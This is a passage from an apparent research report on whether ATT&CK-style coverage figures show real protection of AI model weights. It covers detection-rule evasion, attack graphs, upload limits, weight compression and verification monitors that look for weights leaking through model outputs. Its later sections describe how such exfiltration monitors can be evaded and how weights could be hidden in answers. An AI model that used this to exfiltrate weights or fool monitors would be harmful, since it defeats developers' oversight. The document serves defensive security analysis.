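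Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the labels also differ when the rules are nearly identical. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for suspicious use of a standard Windows tool that looks up internet addresses, and Splunk's differs mainly by including one extra option. Elastic labels the activity as a way for attackers to communicate with a computer they control, while Splunk labels it as a way to remove data. Based on these two rules alone, Splunk would get credit for covering a data-removal technique and Elastic would not, although the rules would raise almost the same alerts.

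When Virkud and colleagues discussed their results with MITRE, one staff member argued that varied labels may not be a problem and could even be good. MITRE's staff think evaluators should examine in detail what a product detects rather than rely on coverage. Virkud and colleagues agree that varied labels are unlikely to trouble experienced analysts who use ATT&CK to explain an alert, but the labels cause problems when someone counts them to measure coverage.

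Labelling a rule with more techniques can also raise a product's measured coverage. About 15 per cent of the commercial rules have more than one label, and one Splunk rule has six. If a product had no other rules for those six techniques, this one rule would add 3 percentage points to its coverage. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure".

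The same problem would affect a catalogue of attacks on model weights, since people would have to decide which controls address which attacks. A developer could ask two assessors to make these decisions separately and publish how often they agreed. If the assessors agreed on only one link in eight, as the vendors did, the coverage percentage would mean very little.

### Rules that can't raise an alarm

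A vendor's rule set shows what customers could detect if they switched on every rule and configured it correctly. Figures from CardinalOps, a vendor that analyses companies' detection rules, suggest that few do. CardinalOps found that companies' central log-monitoring systems covered an average of 21 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques, although the companies already collected enough data to detect more than 90 per cent (Help Net Security, *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*). On average, 13 per cent of their rules could never raise an alarm, for example because a log was set up wrongly or lacked a field the rule needed. The sample included more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of working systems, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025).

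Another vendor, Conifers, reported worse results in September 2026. It found that 47 per cent of 14,652 detections needed fixing, according to *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026). The two vendors' figures don't conflict, because "needs fixing" is much broader than "can never raise an alarm". Both figures deserve some caution because the companies gain customers when detection rules appear to be in bad shape.

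*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) points out that companies that import generic rules may also end up with useless ones, written for equipment they don't own. Those rules still carry ATT&CK labels, so they can raise a coverage figure without protecting anything. An AI developer that bought a standard rule set for office computers could add many such labels without detecting anything new on the servers that hold its weights.

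### Small changes that defeat a working rule

A detection rule can work as intended and still miss an attack. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 public Sigma rules that look for suspicious programs starting on Windows computers. Where possible, they carried out the malicious action that a rule describes and confirmed that it triggered the rule. They then looked for a differently worded command that did the same thing without triggering that rule or any others that the original command had not triggered.

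| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided completely | 110 | 38% |
| Avoided in part | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly avoidable, but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken as written | 12 | 4% |
| No way round found | 100 | 34% |

The team found a way to evade 129 of the 280 rules that weren't broken, or 46 per cent. If all the unconfirmed cases could be evaded too, the share would be 64 per cent.

The team changed the commands by adding characters that the computer ignores, replacing an option with a synonym, leaving out optional text, reordering options or writing a value in a different notation. An attacker needs no new tools or software flaws to make these changes, and might even avoid a rule by accident. Because Sigma rules are public, a careful attacker can also test commands against them in advance and keep the ones that raise no alarm.

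The rules date from February 2021 and use only one kind of log entry, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer rules or other logs, but the underlying problem is likely to persist. Uetz and colleagues argue that nobody can write a rule for every variation, and that fixing the affected rules one by one is practically impossible. They instead trained a system to recognise commands that resemble known attacks more than normal activity. On data from a network with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70 per cent of their 512 altered commands without a false alarm, a considerable improvement that still left about 150 undetected.

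*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) tests other detection methods against attacks altered in 11 ways, such as reordering parts of a web request or adding meaningless ones. One of these methods, Poirot, compares a computer's recorded activity with a diagram of a known attack and scores how well they match. For the altered attacks it missed, Poirot found no possible match to score, so making the alarm more sensitive could not help, and it missed them at every threshold from 2 to 12.

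An attacker can also switch to a different technique. To address this, *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* proposes a system called ARMS. It starts from an existing rule, identifies other techniques that would be possible on the organisation's equipment, and uses a language model to help write rules for them. ARMS could suit AI developers, whose equipment is unusual, but the new rules would still need testing.

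Uetz and colleagues completely evaded 110 rules and could not evade 100 others, but a coverage table would show the same tick for both groups. This illustrates the warning about labels that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense drew from its 144 Sigma rules.

### Replaying known techniques

The easiest way to check whether an attack marked as covered is detected or stopped is to carry out the technique and see whether the control responds. Atomic Red Team, a public library used as a source for part of the Implementation Catalog, contains small tests for this purpose. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* suggests using it and similar libraries regularly. Repeated tests would reveal a rule that had stopped working, perhaps because an administrator had changed a log's settings.

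SCYTHE, a security vendor, offers 140 Sigma rules that it says have passed testing. It pairs rules with Atomic Red Team tests, and a rule passes only if it raises an alarm when the test performs the real technique. A pass is much better evidence of detection than a coverage label. Such tests would expose most of the rules that CardinalOps found could never raise an alarm.

But a replay shows only that the control recognises the version of the attack that was tested. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) explains that different tools can carry out the same behaviour in different ways, so one test case is not enough to judge coverage. In Uetz and colleagues' experiment, all 129 rules that could be evaded had raised an alarm when the team replayed the original attack, so a replay test would have passed them all.

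Replays can also encourage defenders to prepare for the test. If a security team knows which file the test creates, it can write a rule for that file and pass. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone outside the security team secretly choose which of several versions of each test to run.

A useful replay for model weights would copy a harmless file of the same size from each place that stores the weights. This would test the controls on data removal without risking the real weights, and it would work for servers running any operating system.

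### MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test commercial security products against a whole attack. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that MITRE has run them since 2018. In each round, MITRE imitates a real group of attackers, using the same tools in the same order, and records whether each product detected each step and how informative its report was. MITRE publishes these observations without scores or rankings.

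Vendors often calculate their own percentages from MITRE's results and advertise them. These percentages can be high partly because vendors decide what to count. Only the two highest of MITRE's detection categories give an administrator an alert that identifies the attacker's purpose and technique, but a vendor can count every category except "none". In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give a rate above 100 per cent. MITRE has changed its measures several times since, and results from 2021 and 2025 aren't comparable.

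MITRE also announces months in advance which attackers an evaluation will imitate, and vendors set up their products for that particular attack. They may even change settings during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that followed a change. An employee of Exabeam, itself a security vendor, described products in a "MITRE mode" that nobody would use in normal operation. A good result therefore shows that a vendor can configure its product to detect an attack it knows about, but not that a customer's version would detect the same attack in normal use.

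Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, a market research company's commentary on an earlier round, treats detection of a well-known group as the minimum customers should expect. It also warns that a product that raises an alert for every technique may produce too many false alarms. One technique in that round was searching through files and directories, which employees do all day, so some customers would sensibly prefer to record it without an alert. An AI developer faces the same choice when its researchers browse and copy saved versions of a model.

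### Red teams that choose their own methods

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses. If the team can choose its own methods, the defenders can't prepare for a known sequence of steps, and the team can try something else when a control blocks it. This test is the closest of the three to a real attack. It can also reveal problems that no catalogue lists, such as a forgotten copy of the weights.

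Unlike thieves, red teams have a fixed budget and must obey the law, so they can't stage an armed robbery or threaten an employee's family. Ten professionals working for several months would roughly match the resources of RAND's OC3 attackers. If they failed to reach the weights, the developer would have some evidence of protection against criminal gangs, but very little about a state operation with 100 people working for a year. The team might also fail because it was unskilled or had too little time, so the developer should publish who the testers were, what access they had and how long they worked.

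Letting a team choose its own attacks also makes the results hard to turn into a coverage percentage. A team that gets in with a stolen password on the first day may never test the building's locks or the server management controllers. Replays can fill those gaps because they work through every entry in the catalogue, including those a real attacker might skip.

Experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. These specifications would match tests to particular attackers and cover the infrastructure around a model as well as the model itself. The experts also ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh for importance. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The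 agenda discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND arranged independent reviews to check for its influence. The case for a common specification still seems sound, because without one a developer can describe almost any test as red-teaming.

### How much can successful tests prove?

Suppose a control stops every attack in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

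**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were higher, n successes in a row would happen less than about one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Approximate bound (3 ÷ n) | Exact bound |
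|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not usable | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

If a control detects or stops an attack in all 30 trials, the result rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. If it fails once in the 30 trials, the bound rises to about 15 per cent. Many coverage tables could offer at most one successful replay as evidence for an entry, and a control that fails nine times out of ten could still pass a single replay.

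In the vendor Elastic's own tests (2025), a rule for detecting attacks through Linux printing software caught all 33 of its team's attempts. By the formula, the rule could still miss up to about 9 per cent of similar attacks. The result is encouraging, but the formula assumes a random sample of the attacks that the rule would face, and Elastic's researchers chose the attempts themselves.

Testers can misuse the bound in other ways. Running the same test 30 times on the same computer adds little evidence, because software usually responds the same way each time. Testing 30 different techniques once each bounds only the average failure rate across the catalogue, and only if the testers picked the techniques at random. It doesn't show that every technique has a failure rate below 10 per cent. To get that bound for each of 36 techniques, a developer would need 30 suitable trials of each, or 1,080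 in total.

Even a properly random sample can understate the risk, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose there are ten ways to carry out a technique and a control stops nine. If testers pick from all ten at random, they have only a 4 per cent chance of missing the gap in 30 trials. But if their test library contains only the nine that the control stops, they could run 1,000 trials without a failure and report an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, even though an attacker who used the tenth way would succeed every time.

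Testers can choose the versions of an attack they think are most likely to get through, as Uetz and colleagues did. The results don't give a statistical estimate of the failure rate, but they are probably more useful to a developer worried about skilled attackers. Testers could reasonably report them as a count, such as "the testers tried 12 ways to avoid this control, and two worked".

### Applying these findings to model weights

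Most of the percentages here concern detection software on office computers. The 48 to 55 per cent coverage figure is for commercial rule sets from 2022, and the 46 per cent of rules that Uetz and colleagues evaded all concerned programs starting on Windows. AI clusters generally run Linux and use specialised software, so the detection rules for them could be better or worse. These studies also don't test physical security or staff vetting, which address many of the attacks on RAND's list.

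The reasons for failure apply to other systems better than the percentages do. Any control that depends on logs can stop working when someone changes the logs, and any alarm that looks for particular wording can miss a reworded command. Controls that don't inspect commands avoid the second problem. For example, if the servers that hold the weights have no internet connection, rewording a command won't create one. Such a control is more likely to fail because someone made an exception to it, such as a temporary connection for maintenance, so testers should look for these exceptions instead of trying hundreds of variations of a command.

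Theft by an insider is harder to test because it can look like ordinary work. Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, advises defenders facing such techniques to start with the one or two that matter most to them and track false alarms, analysts' workload and missed detections. An AI developer could start with the copying of saved models. A red team member with a researcher's login could make some of the copies, and the developer could then count how many its analysts missed.

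Detecting a theft also doesn't guarantee stopping it. At 10 gigabits per second, copying two terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes. If the alarm sounds in the first minute and the security team responds an hour later, a detection test would count this as a success even though the thief had the complete weights. The developer should let a mock theft run until someone stops it, then record how much of the file had already left.

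## Can coverage be high while a route to the weights stays open?

A developer can cover most of a catalogue and still leave a complete route to its model weights open. Coverage counts techniques individually, but a thief needs only one series of techniques that works from start to finish. In the invented catalogue of ten techniques, Programme A addresses seven but leaves such a series open, while Programme B addresses only three but leaves none open.

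### Counting routes

Suppose an attacker must get in, reach the weights and remove them, using one technique for each stage. If there are four techniques for getting in and three for each of the other stages, and they can be combined freely, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 attack paths.

Programme A has one gap in each stage: insiders (T4), the server management network (T7) and physical removal (T10). Together these gaps form a complete path, which one dishonest data-centre technician might be able to follow alone. An assessor who counted paths instead of techniques would give Programme A 97 per cent, because it blocks the other 35 paths. That figure would be even more misleading than 70 per cent, since a thief needs only one open path.

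Programme B does nothing about the first two stages, but it addresses direct upload, slow transfer and physical removal, and every path has to end with one of these. If its controls worked perfectly, an attacker could reach the weights but not take them away.

To close every path in this catalogue, a programme has to cover every technique in at least one stage. Otherwise, an attacker can reach the weights by using one uncovered technique from each stage. A programme can therefore score as high as 70 per cent with a path still open, and as low as 30 per cent with every path closed. The table includes every possible choice of techniques to cover.

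| Techniques covered | Possible choices | Choices that close every path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 120 | 2 (2%) |
| 5 of 10 | 252 | 48 (19%) |
| 7 of 10 | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| 8 of 10 | 45 | 45 (100%) |

Higher coverage makes an open path less likely if developers choose at random which techniques to cover. They don't, and the techniques they leave until last may well form a path, as Programme A's do. With a longer catalogue, a path can also stay open at a much higher score. On a list of 38 entries, the length of RAND's, a three-step path could stay open at 35 out of 38, or 92 per cent.

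### Attack graphs and cut sets

An attack graph is a map of all the paths an attacker could take. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, credits the term to *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), by Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They proposed a map in which each point represents a stage of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's access to a particular machine, and each line represents an action that takes the attacker from one stage to another. Their system would draw the map from a database of known attacks, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker, so the map of the same network would be larger if the attacker were a state agency than if the attacker were an amateur.

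A cut set is a group of techniques that includes at least one from every complete path, so blocking the whole group blocks every path. The three removal techniques that Programme B addresses form a cut set, but the seven techniques that Programme A addresses do not. Some authors define the term from the attacker's side. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), a minimal cut set is a smallest combination of components whose compromise is enough for the attack to succeed.

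Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, call the defender's version a "critical set" and give an example with two machines behind a firewall. An intruder who wants full control of the machine with the database has four kinds of attack available. Every route requires three of them, so blocking any one of those three closes every route. Blocking the fourth, which exploits a flaw in a remote login program, leaves a route open, although the intruder can no longer use it without setting off an alarm. Coverage is 25 per cent in either case, because the defender has blocked one attack out of four.

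A computer can quickly check whether a set of controls closes every path by deleting the actions that the controls prevent and looking for any remaining path to the goal. But Jha and colleagues show that finding the smallest cut set is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the map grows. Their shortcut repeatedly blocks the attack involved in the most remaining paths. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but they prove a limit on how much larger.

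### When controls sometimes fail

Real controls don't work perfectly, as the tests of detection rules showed. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), a case study of an industrial control system, allows for this by having each control reduce the chance that a step succeeds, without removing the step from the attack graph.

Suppose an attacker gets past each control one time in ten, the controls fail independently, and uncovered steps always succeed. The chance of completing a path is then the product of the chances at each step. Jha and colleagues assume that the intruder takes the route most likely to succeed, which is sensible when planning for a capable attacker who has studied the system.

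| Programme | Technique coverage | Fewest controls on any path | Chance of success on the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| A, plus a control on physical removal | 80% | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.1 |
| B, plus controls on all ways to reach the weights | 60% | 2 | 0.01 |
| All ten techniques covered | 100% | 3 | 0.001 |

The programme with 60 per cent coverage is ten times harder to defeat than the one with 80 per cent. The third column shows why, and the figure there may be the most useful single number to report beside coverage. It is also easy to calculate for a large map because, as Phillips and Swiler point out, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ordinary shortest-route methods can find the attacker's best path.

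Extra controls often raise coverage without reducing the attacker's chance of success. If Programme B added protection against stolen staff credentials, its coverage would rise to 40 per cent, but the attacker would use one of the other three ways in and still succeed one time in ten.

### Controls that fail together

The figure of 0.001 for full coverage depends on the controls failing independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one login system, which fails 2 per cent of the time and takes every control down with it. The attacker's chance becomes:

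**0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021**

The shared login system has made a theft 21 times more likely, even though coverage is still 100 per cent. It now accounts for about 95 per cent of the remaining risk. Making each of the other controls ten times more reliable would therefore reduce the chance of theft only from 0.021 to 0.020, while halving the login system's failure rate would reduce it to 0.011. The shared login also removes most of the benefit of having three layers. The chance of theft under Programme B rises only from 0.1 to 0.118, so full coverage is now less than six times harder to defeat than Programme B, down from 100 times.

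An assessor can look for shared failures by asking what each control depends on, such as a login system, a supplier, a log server or an administrator. If the controls at every step of a path share a dependency, the path has fewer independent controls than the map suggests. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the links between buildings. Data has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product shouldn't expose the data.

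An attacker's successes can also be correlated. Phillips and Swiler noticed that attackers who gain access to one user's account often gain access to another's. They suggested treating an attack that needs both accounts as a single event, because multiplying the two probabilities would make the attack look harder than it is.

### Attackers who try again

If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

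**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

An attacker who makes twenty attempts against Programme B, where each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a programme with full coverage and no shared failures, the chance is 2 per cent.

But the 2 per cent figure holds only if an attacker who fails at any step has to start again from outside. An intruder who fails to reach the weights may still be inside the network. If the attacker keeps all the access already gained and can make 20 attempts at each of the three stages, the chance of passing each stage is 88 per cent and the chance of passing all three is 68 per cent. The controls are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether anyone notices the failed attempts and removes the intruder. A control that blocks an attack silently is therefore worth much less than one that also raises an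 alarm.

An intruder who is already inside could also wait for a shared failure. If the login system has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given week, it has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year.

### Limiting how much data can leave

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave a data centre either physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. Removal is therefore a natural choke point that many attack paths must pass through, and it suits weights particularly well because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its connections, whatever method they used.

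A limit on outgoing data therefore works against entry techniques that nobody has catalogued, and it can also work when detection fails. *Prevent Exfiltration*, one of the controls in the draft SL5 standard, calls for a physical cap, enforced by hardware, on data leaving the systems that can read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of these systems in a single building and move any data above the cap on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

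The time a thief needs is:

**days = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × data that can leave unnoticed each day)**

At 10 GB a day, a thief needs 200 days to steal 2 TB of weights. If the thief can first compress the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 12.5 days. To bring that back to 200 days, the developer would have to cut the amount that can leave unnoticed to 0.625 GB a day.

#### How low can the limit go?

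The upload cap has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues that the total text a developer's best model produces may not be much larger than the model's weights. Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth. The books would take up about as much space as the weights if compressed to 1 bit per token, and about 10 TB if compressed to 0.1 bits. A small experiment with weaker models achieved less than 1 bit per token but suggested that 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

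Upload limits give less protection to a small, popular model. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered a leak of 128 bytes per user session from a 0.64 TB model. The theft would take about 45 years at 10 million sessions a month, but less than six months at a billion sessions a month.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues looked for ways to shrink the answers. They used a language model tuned to the topic to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing any of the text. If that let a developer cut the unnoticed flow in the example from 10 GB to 1 GB a day, the 12.5 days would become 125.

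They also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which the powerful model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers and a weaker model, to which the limit doesn't apply, writes the reply. This recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the difference in performance between the two models on easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. A limit this strict would therefore lose much of the powerful model's advantage, at least on difficult questions.

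#### What compression changes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a thief could shrink a model. Unlike a developer, who needs a compressed model to run efficiently, a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

The team reports that a model of 1.5 billion parameters lost 1.6 percentage points on a general knowledge test after 16-fold compression. (The stored size fell from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is nearer 14-fold.) A model of 7 billion parameters, compressed about tenfold, did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on the same test, although the team gave it much less repair training. Measurements of the weights suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, but the team didn't check whether those compressed models still worked well.

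A developer should therefore plan for 16-fold compression without treating it as an established figure for frontier models. If the 2 TB in the example has already been compressed fourfold for everyday use, reaching 16-fold in total shrinks it only another fourfold, and the theft takes 50 days.

Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a thief would need to steal a model the size of GPT-4 by hiding it in answers to 200,000 fake or hijacked accounts. On their assumptions, text alone would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and four days with it. Adding images therefore helps the thief more than compression does. A developer can restrict a thief on the language model's servers to roughly the volume of text by keeping the image generator on separate servers and limiting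 what the language model's servers can send to it.

They tested three changes to the weights as well:

- **Training the model to resist compression** made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. In the example above, that would add about a day to the 12.5.
- **Regularly rearranging the weights**, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, failed in a test on one layer, which the team could realign cheaply. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.
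- **A hidden watermark** recording when and where a copy was in use took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training. The team didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

The watermark was the most successful of the three, but it helps identify a stolen model rather than prevent the theft, so an assessor shouldn't count it as closing a path.

#### Checking the model's answers

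A thief who controls the server can hide data in ordinary-looking answers by choosing slightly different words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to check for this. A model picks each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a trusted server can rerun a sample of the prompts with it and see whether the answers match. Tiny numerical differences between computers cause some mismatches even when no one has tampered with the answers, so a thief can still hide a little data among them.

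In a test on a model of 30 billion parameters, the check slowed this kind of theft more than 200-fold. The team estimates that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their analysis assumes the weights can't be compressed, but 16-fold compression would cut 200 days to 12.5. The method also assumes that the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leaves by any other route.

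*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that an alarm based on the earlier method's most serious warning went off for nearly every stream of harmless traffic. The paper's replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as normal traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. On four models, it caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could work more carefully, and on one model the alarm caught none of these attacks within 250 answers.

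The fastest of those missed attacks leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. A thief who already had an encrypted backup from a storage supplier might need only the key. That is a separate path on an attack graph, and a limit designed to stop terabyte-scale leaks would not close it.

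#### Routes that avoid the limit

The most obvious way around a limit on outgoing data is to physically carry the weights out, which is one of Programme A's three gaps. The limit also protects only the copies behind it, so a copy on a researcher's laptop or at a customer's site needs separate protection. An intruder might instead leave the weights in place and run the model without supervision on the developer's own computers. Redwood Research considers this less damaging than a full theft but still potentially very harmful.

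Greenblatt estimated a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to overcome a data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt acknowledges in the essay not being a security expert. The estimates also depend on how much text developers' models produce, which the developers know better than outsiders do.

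### Reading coverage as a chance of prevention

People may take 70 per cent coverage to mean that the controls would stop 70 per cent of attacks. ServiceNow's *Technique mitigation coverage definitions* (2026), part of the documentation for the company's business software, encourages this reading. It rates coverage of 61 to 80 per cent as "Very Good", meaning that the chance of an attack is low and the controls can prevent one in 61 to 80 per cent of scenarios. It rates coverage of 21 to 40 per cent as "Fair", with a high chance of attack.

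If a developer applied this scale to the whole catalogue, Programme A would rate as very good and Programme B as fair. Yet an attacker who knows the system always succeeds against Programme A and succeeds one time in ten against Programme B. The scale may be meant for one technique at a time, since its top band refers to an attack "using this technique". Even then, preventing 70 per cent of the known ways to carry out a technique stops 70 per cent of attempts only if attackers use all the known ways equally often.

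The chance that Programme A stops a theft depends on how the attacker chooses what to try. If its controls work perfectly, it stops 70 per cent of attackers who try one technique picked at random and then give up, 97 per cent of those who pick a complete path at random, and none of those who pick the best path. Coverage equals this chance only for the first kind of attacker, which is the least realistic.

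*The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the market research company Forrester, makes a related criticism of companies that tick off the techniques they can detect. An attack is a sequence, and many of its individual steps look like normal work. Forrester describes its own coverage measure as a "high-water mark", meaning the most that a product might detect, which is much safer than describing it as a probability.

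### Covering the easy entries

A security team that has to raise its coverage will naturally start with the cheapest entries. Suppose insiders, the management network and physical removal each cost five units to control, and every other technique in the example costs one. With a budget of seven units, the team gets its highest score from Programme A, which reaches 70 per cent coverage but leaves a path open. Programme B costs the same, with one unit each for direct upload and slow transfer and five for physical removal. It leaves no path open but reaches only 30 per cent coverage, so a team rewarded for its score will choose Programme A.

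This can happen even when a team acts in good faith. The team might reasonably deal with the seven easy problems first and plan to return to the others next year. But a score of 70 per cent can make the remaining work seem less urgent, especially when each expensive control would add only 10 points.

A developer could instead reward the team for raising the minimum number of controls on any path to the weights. Covering another easy entry would then earn nothing unless it raised that minimum. The team could still inflate the score by leaving a connection off the map, so someone outside the team should check the map before anyone calculates the score.

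### What if the map is wrong?

The main weakness of path-based measures is that they need an accurate map of the system. Phillips and Swiler expected that describing a network by hand would be tedious and error-prone, so they wanted software to collect most of the information. They hadn't yet generated a map of realistic size. Maps also grow quickly. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four attacks and some other details to their small example, the map grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 connections. An AI developer with thousands of servers would have to group similar machines, and might lose an important difference between them.

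The probabilities are also uncertain. Phillips and Swiler thought these estimates would almost certainly be too inaccurate to justify examining only the best path, and recommended examining all the paths that were nearly as good. They also warned that the attack database and network description, which the software uses to draw the map, would be valuable to an attacker, so a developer would have to protect both.

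Broad coverage helps protect against mistakes in the map. A connection missing from the map does the most damage to a programme that depends on one stage. Suppose the developer has forgotten a temporary internet connection for maintenance, which gives the attacker an eleventh technique that no control covers. Programme B's coverage falls only from 30 to 27 per cent, but the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 1. If the developer had covered all ten known techniques, the attacker would still have to get past controls at the first two stages, and the chance would be 0.01.

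Programme A also gives defenders more time. An attacker who picks techniques at random has a 75 per cent chance of meeting one of its controls at entry, and a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one by the end of the second stage. The attacker doesn't meet Programme B's controls until the weights are about to leave, when the security team may have only minutes to act.

Broad coverage is especially effective against attackers with few options. The criminals in the earlier example could use only stolen credentials, an exposed service, an unprotected checkpoint and direct upload. Programme A has a control at every stage of every path open to them, so with the same one-in-ten failure rate they succeed one time in 1,000, compared with one time in ten against Programme B. But a state agency that can use all ten techniques is ten times more likely to succeed against Programme A than against Programme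 B.

If a developer that already has Programme A controlled physical removal next, the state agency's chance of success would fall from certainty to one in ten, while the criminals' would stay at one in 1,000. Adding any of the three missing controls would give the same result on this map, but controlling physical removal would also complete coverage of the last stage, which helps against ways in that nobody has thought of.

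## Do organisations with more controls suffer fewer breaches?

Organisations with more controls probably do suffer fewer breaches, at least among ordinary companies, but the evidence is weak and hard to interpret. Unlike an attack graph, which shows what an attacker could do if the map and its probabilities are right, breach records show what happened to real companies. Researchers have mostly compared those records with cruder scores than coverage of an attack catalogue, such as the number of controls a company says it has.

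### Why careful companies can look worse

*SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk research by Woods and Böhme, explains how security can look harmful in simple statistical comparisons, where companies that spend more on security or install more updates suffer more compromises. Once researchers account for the threats a company faces and how exposed it is, security helps explain which companies are compromised, especially if researchers measure security in several ways.

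An invented example with 200 companies shows how the reversal happens.

| | Many controls | Few controls |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 36 breaches at 90 firms (40%) | 6 breaches at 10 firms (60%) |
| Furniture shops | 1 breach at 10 firms (10%) | 18 breaches at 90 firms (20%) |
| All firms | 37 breaches at 100 firms (37%) | 24 breaches at 100 firms (24%) |

Controls reduce breaches at both banks and shops. But most of the firms with many controls are banks, which attract more attacks, so the bottom row makes controls appear to increase breaches. Real financial companies seem to follow a similar pattern. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (*The drivers of cyber risk*, 2020) used a database of more than 100,000 cyber events and found that the financial sector faced more attacks than other sectors but had lower average costs, which they attribute to its proportionately higher spending on IT security.

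Companies also buy controls after a breach. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. They counted how many of five basic security functions, such as protection and recovery, each organisation covered with at least one product. In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims covered 1.54 functions on average and the others 1.51. By 2022 the victims covered 2.42 and the others 1.93. A researcher with only the 2022 data would find that the attacked organisations had wider coverage on average.

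The 2018 figures also give little support to the idea that coverage predicts breaches, because they barely differ between companies that were later breached and those that weren't. But with 102 pairs, the study could have missed a modest difference, and owning a product is weak evidence of how well a company uses it.

Better monitoring distorts the comparison too. A company that watches its network closely will find intrusions that a careless company never notices, so its record will look worse.

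### A survey of Israeli companies

Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the timing problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by using an official Israeli survey. Their sample was 993 companies that knew about security guidance the government had issued in June 2017. Each company reported which of 20 controls it had, and the average was 15. The outcome was whether the company had had to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months, and 46 per cent had.

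In a plain regression adjusted for organisation size, industry and internet use, each extra control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of an incident, but this result is misleading.

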